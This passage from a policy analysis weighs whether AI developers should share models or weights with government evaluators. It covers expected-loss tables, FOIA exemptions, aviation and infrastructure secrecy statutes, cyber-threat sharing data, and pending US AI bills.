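| Harmful use by another agency | 4% × 100 = 4.0 | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 4% × 100 = 4 | 2% × 100 = 2 |
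| Theft | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 1% × 5,000 = 50 | 1% × 5,000 = 50 |
| **Total expected loss** | **12.0** | **3.8** | **1,579** | **68** |
| **Benefit** | **10** | **10** | **20** | **20** |
| **Should the company share?** | **No** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

The law changes a company's decision about whether to give evaluators access to a model through an interface. Most of the benefit to the company is protection from records requests, because Exemption 4, the CRADA statute and the Trade Secrets Act together make it unlikely that NIST would release the model's saved answers. The Trade Secrets Act also deters some leaks, but not many, because prosecutors rarely use it. A clause in an MOU or CRADA that limits officials to safety testing halves the chance that another agency uses the results against the company. The 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law would have a similar effect for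 reports of cyber threats.

The law reduces the expected cost of sharing the weights even more in absolute terms, because Exemption 4 removes nearly all of the risk from records requests. But the company still shouldn't share them, because theft alone has an expected cost of $50 million, which would outweigh the $20 million benefit even if the law eliminated every other risk.

The table assumes the company never recovers anything. Compensation would lower the cost of a loss but not its probability. If a binding CRADA gave the company a 50% chance of recovering 40% of its loss from a leak, the average cost of a leak under interface access would fall from $30 million to $24 million, and the expected loss from $0.9 million to $0.72 million. That gain is small, and the company has already decided to grant interface access without it. Even if the government somehow agreed to pay $1 billion in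 compensation for stolen weights without a dispute, the expected cost of theft would still be $40 million, twice the benefit.

Better security would justify sharing the weights if it cut the chance of theft from 1% to less than 0.04%. The other losses come to $18 million, so the expected loss from theft must be below $2 million. Classification is the legal tool that helps most, but it can also reduce the benefit of sharing by keeping the results from the company's engineers.

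These conclusions depend on the company having much more to lose by sharing its weights than by giving interface access. In the example, losing the weights does at least 100 times as much harm as a records release, leak or theft under interface access, while sharing them only doubles the benefit. A developer that planned to publish its weights next month would have much less to lose and might reasonably hand them over.

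A launch delay could also lead a company to refuse interface access, even if the law protected it well. If the model would earn $5 million a day and the tests delayed the launch by two days, the lost revenue would cancel the entire $10 million benefit.

Pressure from officials, by contrast, gives companies a reason to share. If the government could keep a model off the market until its maker handed over the weights, and the launch was worth $100 million, the benefit of sharing would exceed the $68 million expected loss. The company would hand over the weights, even though its secrets would be no safer than before.

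## Statutes for voluntary sharing in other industries, and bills for AI

Airlines, utilities and network operators often learn of dangers before the government does, and they may keep quiet if a report could reach a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer. Congress has tried to encourage such reports through three programmes, promising by statute to keep them secret. It has passed no such statute for AI testing. Several bills would change what developers must disclose, but they deal with secrecy mostly in passing.

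### Aviation safety data

*Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (49 U.S.C. 40123), a 1996 statute, bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from disclosing voluntarily submitted safety and security information if the agency's head finds that disclosure would "inhibit the voluntary provision of that type of information." The head must also find that such information helps the agency do its safety and security work and that withholding it is consistent with that work.

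The statute supports programmes such as the Aviation Safety Action Program, through which airline employees report hazards and their own mistakes, and Flight Operational Quality Assurance, in which airlines analyse data from routine flights.

The ban on disclosure still applies when the FAA passes the information to another agency and, since May 2024, to any third party. An AI company has to negotiate that protection with NIST. The 2024 amendment also includes the FOIA citation that the 2021 CRADA extension lacks, so the aviation wording is a better model for an AI statute.

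A companion provision, the U.S. Code's *Limitation on disclosure of safety information* (49 U.S.C. 44735), doesn't require those findings. It bars the FAA from releasing certain voluntary reports to the public, unless the FAA has removed the details that identify people and companies.

The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) sets out further exceptions. The agency can publish anonymous summaries to explain why it is changing a policy or regulation. It can also disclose information to correct an unresolved danger or to pursue a criminal case.

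The statute doesn't protect an airline's own copy of a report. After a Comair flight crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, the airline argued that its employees' safety reports were privileged. A federal judge disagreed in 2008, because Congress had restricted disclosure by the FAA but hadn't created a privilege for airlines in lawsuits. An AI company covered by the same kind of statute could still have to give its classifier description to someone who sued it.

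It is hard to say how much the statute increased participation. The main programmes were only starting in the mid-1990s, so there is little to compare them with. They also give employees another reason to take part, because the FAA normally doesn't punish an honest mistake they report through the Aviation Safety Action Program. Agencies seem to have used the statute fairly rarely to refuse records requests. ProPublica counted 19 such claims by the Transportation Department in data from about 2008 and 2009.

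The comparison with AI is weakest on anonymity. The FAA can pool reports from many airlines and thousands of flights, so a summary needn't reveal whose pilot made an error. Only five developers share models with the Commerce Department centre, so a description of an unusual safeguard could identify its maker. Airlines also have less to lose commercially, since a report about a confusing runway sign doesn't help a rival compete.

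In the 2024 law, Congress told the FAA to review its rules so that they protect information "submitted, collected, or obtained" under voluntary safety programmes. A rule with those words would be very useful for AI. In the running example, it could cover the evaluators' own account of the successful attack as well as the classifier description, which would close the largest gap in Exemption 4. It would add no protection for the release date, because that isn't safety information.

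### Protected critical infrastructure information

Congress passed a broader statute in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to encourage owners of power stations, pipelines and networks to tell the new Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in those systems. Under 6 U.S.C. 673, the law protects information that isn't customarily public about the security of critical infrastructure. The protection applies only if the company submits the information voluntarily, with a written statement that it expects protection under the law. A company that gives the information orally can send the statement soon afterwards.

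The statute exempts this information from FOIA and state records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither government bodies nor private parties can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Federal employees who knowingly disclose it without authority face up to a year in prison and lose their jobs. As with the Trade Secrets Act, though, the company can't sue to enforce the law.

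There are exceptions for criminal investigations and prosecutions, and for disclosure to Congress and the Government Accountability Office. Officials can act on the same facts if they obtain them another way. They can also warn the public about a threat, as long as they protect the source and any proprietary details.

The department created its programme for receiving these submissions after the statute passed, so there is no earlier participation rate to compare with the later one. Companies had also been informally telling other agencies about weaknesses, which makes any estimate of the statute's effect doubtful.

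These terms come closest to what an AI developer would want, because they limit use as well as disclosure. A developer could report a flaw without worrying that a regulator would attach the report to a civil complaint. But the existing statute probably can't help the company in the running example. It covers submissions to Homeland Security, not to NIST. It also covers only information about critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. The danger of a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent comes from its use rather than from its loss, so the classifier description hardly fits.

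A copy of the statute for AI would also prevent a regulator from using a company's own report as evidence when seeking a court order to stop a dangerous launch. Officials could still warn the public, and the regulator could run its own tests, but testing would take time.

### Participation under the 2015 cybersecurity-sharing law

The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets companies and agencies exchange cyber threat indicators in real time. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched it in 2016 to carry out the 2015 law, so companies that use the service get the law's FOIA exemption and protection from lawsuits.

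The Homeland Security Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has tracked the service since then. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
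| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Legal protection isn't enough to keep companies sharing. The law was in force throughout these years, and participation rose by more than half between 2017 and 2020 but then fell by about two thirds. The table can't show how much companies would have shared without the law, because the service didn't exist before it.

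In 2024 the inspector general blamed management for much of the fall, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The agency had no strategy for recruiting organisations to supply data, and in May 2022 it stopped promoting the service without explanation. It had planned an online marketplace to advertise the service but never launched it. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research.

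The volume of indicators fell by 93% from 2020 to 2022, mainly because one federal agency left. That agency had contributed about 9 million indicators. It left over unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into the shared one.

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one private cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. It added more than 4 million to each, so everyone else together shared at most about 2.3 million. The total could collapse again if that company leaves.

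The number of indicators shared is also a poor measure of their value. DHS OIG's earlier report, *Additional Progress Needed Improve Information Sharing under Cybersecurity Act 2015*, found that the agency had made limited progress in improving the information's quality. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, objected to the 2024 findings because the agency has other ways to share threats in real time. Some organisations may have kept sharing through those channels instead.

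In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), several industry associations warned that a lapse in the law would undermine "longstanding information-sharing practices" and the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The associations have an interest in keeping protection from lawsuits, but their warning is consistent with the table. A company's lawyers might forbid sharing if the law lapsed, even if its engineers don't bother to share while it is in force. Monthly sharing figures from the law's two lapses would be a better test of the warning.

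Whether anyone can rely on the cyber information-sharing law may depend on Senate politics. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, but a single senator can still slow a bill.

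AI testing differs from indicator sharing in ways that limit the comparison. A typical indicator might be the internet address of a server that sends malware, and software can share millions of them. AI developers share a few very valuable things with a small team, and they benefit directly when the team finds a flaw. A lack of publicity is therefore less likely to make them leave the programme.

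However, two of the service's problems could easily recur in AI testing. First, the centre, like the service, depends on a handful of participants, so losing one developer would remove a large part of its access to unreleased models. Second, the federal agency that left the service was worried about the security of the system itself. A company asked to put its weights on a government network would have the same worry, and a FOIA exemption wouldn't address it.

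### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed proposal for AI is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They released it for comment on June 4, before formally introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

Section 111 would make developers publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, covering the model's release date, restrictions, risk assessments and mitigations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft's main secrecy clause applies to these publications. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says, "Redactions are permitted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety,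 or national security."

This list is broader than Exemption 4 because it includes public safety, so a company could leave out a working attack without having to show commercial harm. But the clause covers what the company publishes and, as summarised, wouldn't govern how NIST handles the classifier description in NIST's files. For that, the company would still depend on Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act and any agreement it had signed.

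The draft would also give the government more sensitive documents. Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. These incidents include theft of model weights and failures of safeguards, according to Mondaq. Under Section 112, private auditors licensed by CAISI would receive "sufficient access to company materials" and send their reports to CAISI. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and the audits.

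Sending reports to the states could be a serious weakness because the Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply to state employees and each state has its own public records law. The summary mentions no FOIA exemption for incident reports or audits and no limit on what states can release. It may have left these protections out, so a developer should check any final text for them. To limit state releases, Congress could follow the 2002 infrastructure statute, which overrides state records laws.

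Making the reports mandatory also changes which protections apply. The aviation and infrastructure statutes protect only voluntary submissions. Exemption 4 can also cover mandatory ones, because the Supreme Court's 2019 test doesn't depend on whether the submission was voluntary. It might protect an audit better than a government test report, since a private auditor is a "person" outside the government.

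The tech industry group NetChoice objected that the audits and data-sharing requirements "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection is partly persuasive because every auditor and state office would hold another copy of the shared data. It is weaker for the largest developers, which already give private testers models without safeguards.

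### The evaluation centre and its testbeds

Section 102 of the draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its reported budget. A permanent centre would at least still exist to keep its promises, and more money could pay for better security. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

The summary places the centre "within the Department of Commerce", under a director whom the Secretary appoints, and doesn't mention NIST's place in the chain of command. A sentence in the bill declaring the centre a federal laboratory would remove any doubt that it could sign CRADAs.

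Section 401 of the draft Great American AI Act would create testbeds where national laboratories, NIST, other public bodies and companies could evaluate AI systems together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Activities would include security assessments and hackathons. With that mix of participants, the testbeds would suit released products better than secret ones, and the sponsors' summary doesn't describe a confidentiality rule for them. To protect its secrets, a developer could ask for a CRADA with the laboratory that runs the testbed.

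Two smaller provisions concern gaps in current law but wouldn't close them. Section 432 would require outside fellows and contractors who do AI work for an agency to certify that they won't perform inherently governmental functions, but the summary doesn't mention any promise of secrecy. Section 321 would have the Government Accountability Office report on whether existing protections for model weights are sufficient, which could help Congress but wouldn't itself prevent theft.

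### Where the bills stand

The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The rules on transparency, incidents and audits went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license the auditors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power makes limits on internal use more important, because the department that tests a company's model could also suspend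 the company's AI development. Neither Saxena nor WLRN reports whether the bill keeps the draft's redaction clause.

Obernolte hoped to combine the pieces for a floor vote in December. In late November he still wanted the House to pass the legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that haven't passed by then expire and must be reintroduced.

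A new version could look quite different. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Developers would have to hand over material on request, which could include source code, training data and model weights. The bill provides for classified testing, so FOIA's Exemption 1 could protect much of the resulting information.

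Under that bill, a company couldn't cite fear of theft as a reason to withhold its weights. The bill would give evaluators access that voluntary sharing isn't publicly known to have produced, but the security of the government's networks would matter far more. It too will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

| | Present law | Great American AI Act draft, as its sponsors summarise it | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
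|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, in reporting, and in audits if they are large | Yes, in testing before deployment |
| Company secrets | Exemption 4, the Trade Secrets Act and any CRADA | Company may redact "trade secrets" from what it publishes | Classification could cover them |
| Evaluators' own findings | Up to five years under a CRADA, or classification | No new protection described | Classification could cover them |
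| Release date | Exemption 4 until launch | Company publishes it at or before launch | No special rule |
| Reports of cyber threats | 2015 law, until December 11, 2026 | 2015 law, until 2035 | No special rule |
| Sharing with states | Federal employees need legal authority to disclose secrets | Attorneys general may receive incident reports and audits | No special rule |

### The case against more secrecy

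Beyond these bills, Congress could pass a statute that protects test material directly, as it did for aviation. Open-government advocates have good reasons to be wary of such a law. When Congress debated the infrastructure law in 2002, critics such as Senator Patrick Leahy warned that companies could hide evidence of a hazard by labelling it critical infrastructure information. An AI developer could similarly send an embarrassing safety study to evaluators and then claim that the whole subject was confidential. A well-drafted law would protect only the government's copy and let regulators obtain the facts elsewhere.

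Secrecy can also protect the government from criticism. The public knows that Automated Indicator Sharing lost most of its participants because an inspector general published the numbers. If a secrecy law had covered those numbers, the agency could have kept describing the service as a success. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the voluntary framework raises the same concern about AI, since outsiders who can't read the rules can't check them or tell whether officials favour particular companies.

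Those who want evaluations published argue that other researchers need to see how a test worked before they can find mistakes in it or compare its result with another model's. They also argue that, without publication, a developer can advertise that the government tested its model without revealing that the model did badly. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote that self-reporting by the industry was insufficient, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. They backed a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would set mandatory public reporting standards for training data and algorithms. The signers included Obernolte and Trahan, whose own draft allows redactions.

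Supporters of confidentiality could reply that the government can publish some of what it learns and keep the rest confidential. The FAA can issue summaries without naming an airline, and Homeland Security can warn of a threat without revealing who reported it. In 2024, the American and British institutes similarly published results from tests of unreleased models.

In the running example, the centre could publish a page reporting that evaluators had tried to get biological weapons advice from the model, how many attempts succeeded, and whether the company's fix worked when they tried again. It would wait until the fix was in place, and would leave out the prompts and the stages of the classifier. The page would be informative for customers and legislators but reveal very little to a rival.

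This answers most of the open-government case well, but it only partly answers the researchers, who can't repeat a test from a success rate alone. The centre could let a few outside researchers read the full report under nondisclosure agreements, and the Government Accountability Office could audit the methods. Neither is as good as open publication, because fewer people would look for errors.

Summaries also can't hide which company they describe when so few companies take part. A developer may lose customers over a bad result even if the centre reveals no secret. That loss isn't a good reason for withholding results, since protecting a method from copying is a different aim from protecting a reputation, and Exemption 4, as courts now read it, already makes roughly that distinction. But a developer that can leave the programme at any time may insist on withholding them anyway, leaving the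 centre to choose between publishing results and keeping its access.

Section 111 of the Great American AI Act draft would have the company redact its own report, and the company would be tempted to redact bad news as a trade secret. The centre would have less reason to protect the company if it wrote the summary, but it answers to officials who stopped it from publishing at all. A statute could require the centre to publish a summary within a fixed time after each test, let the company object to particular passages, and give an inspector general the full report to compare with the summary.
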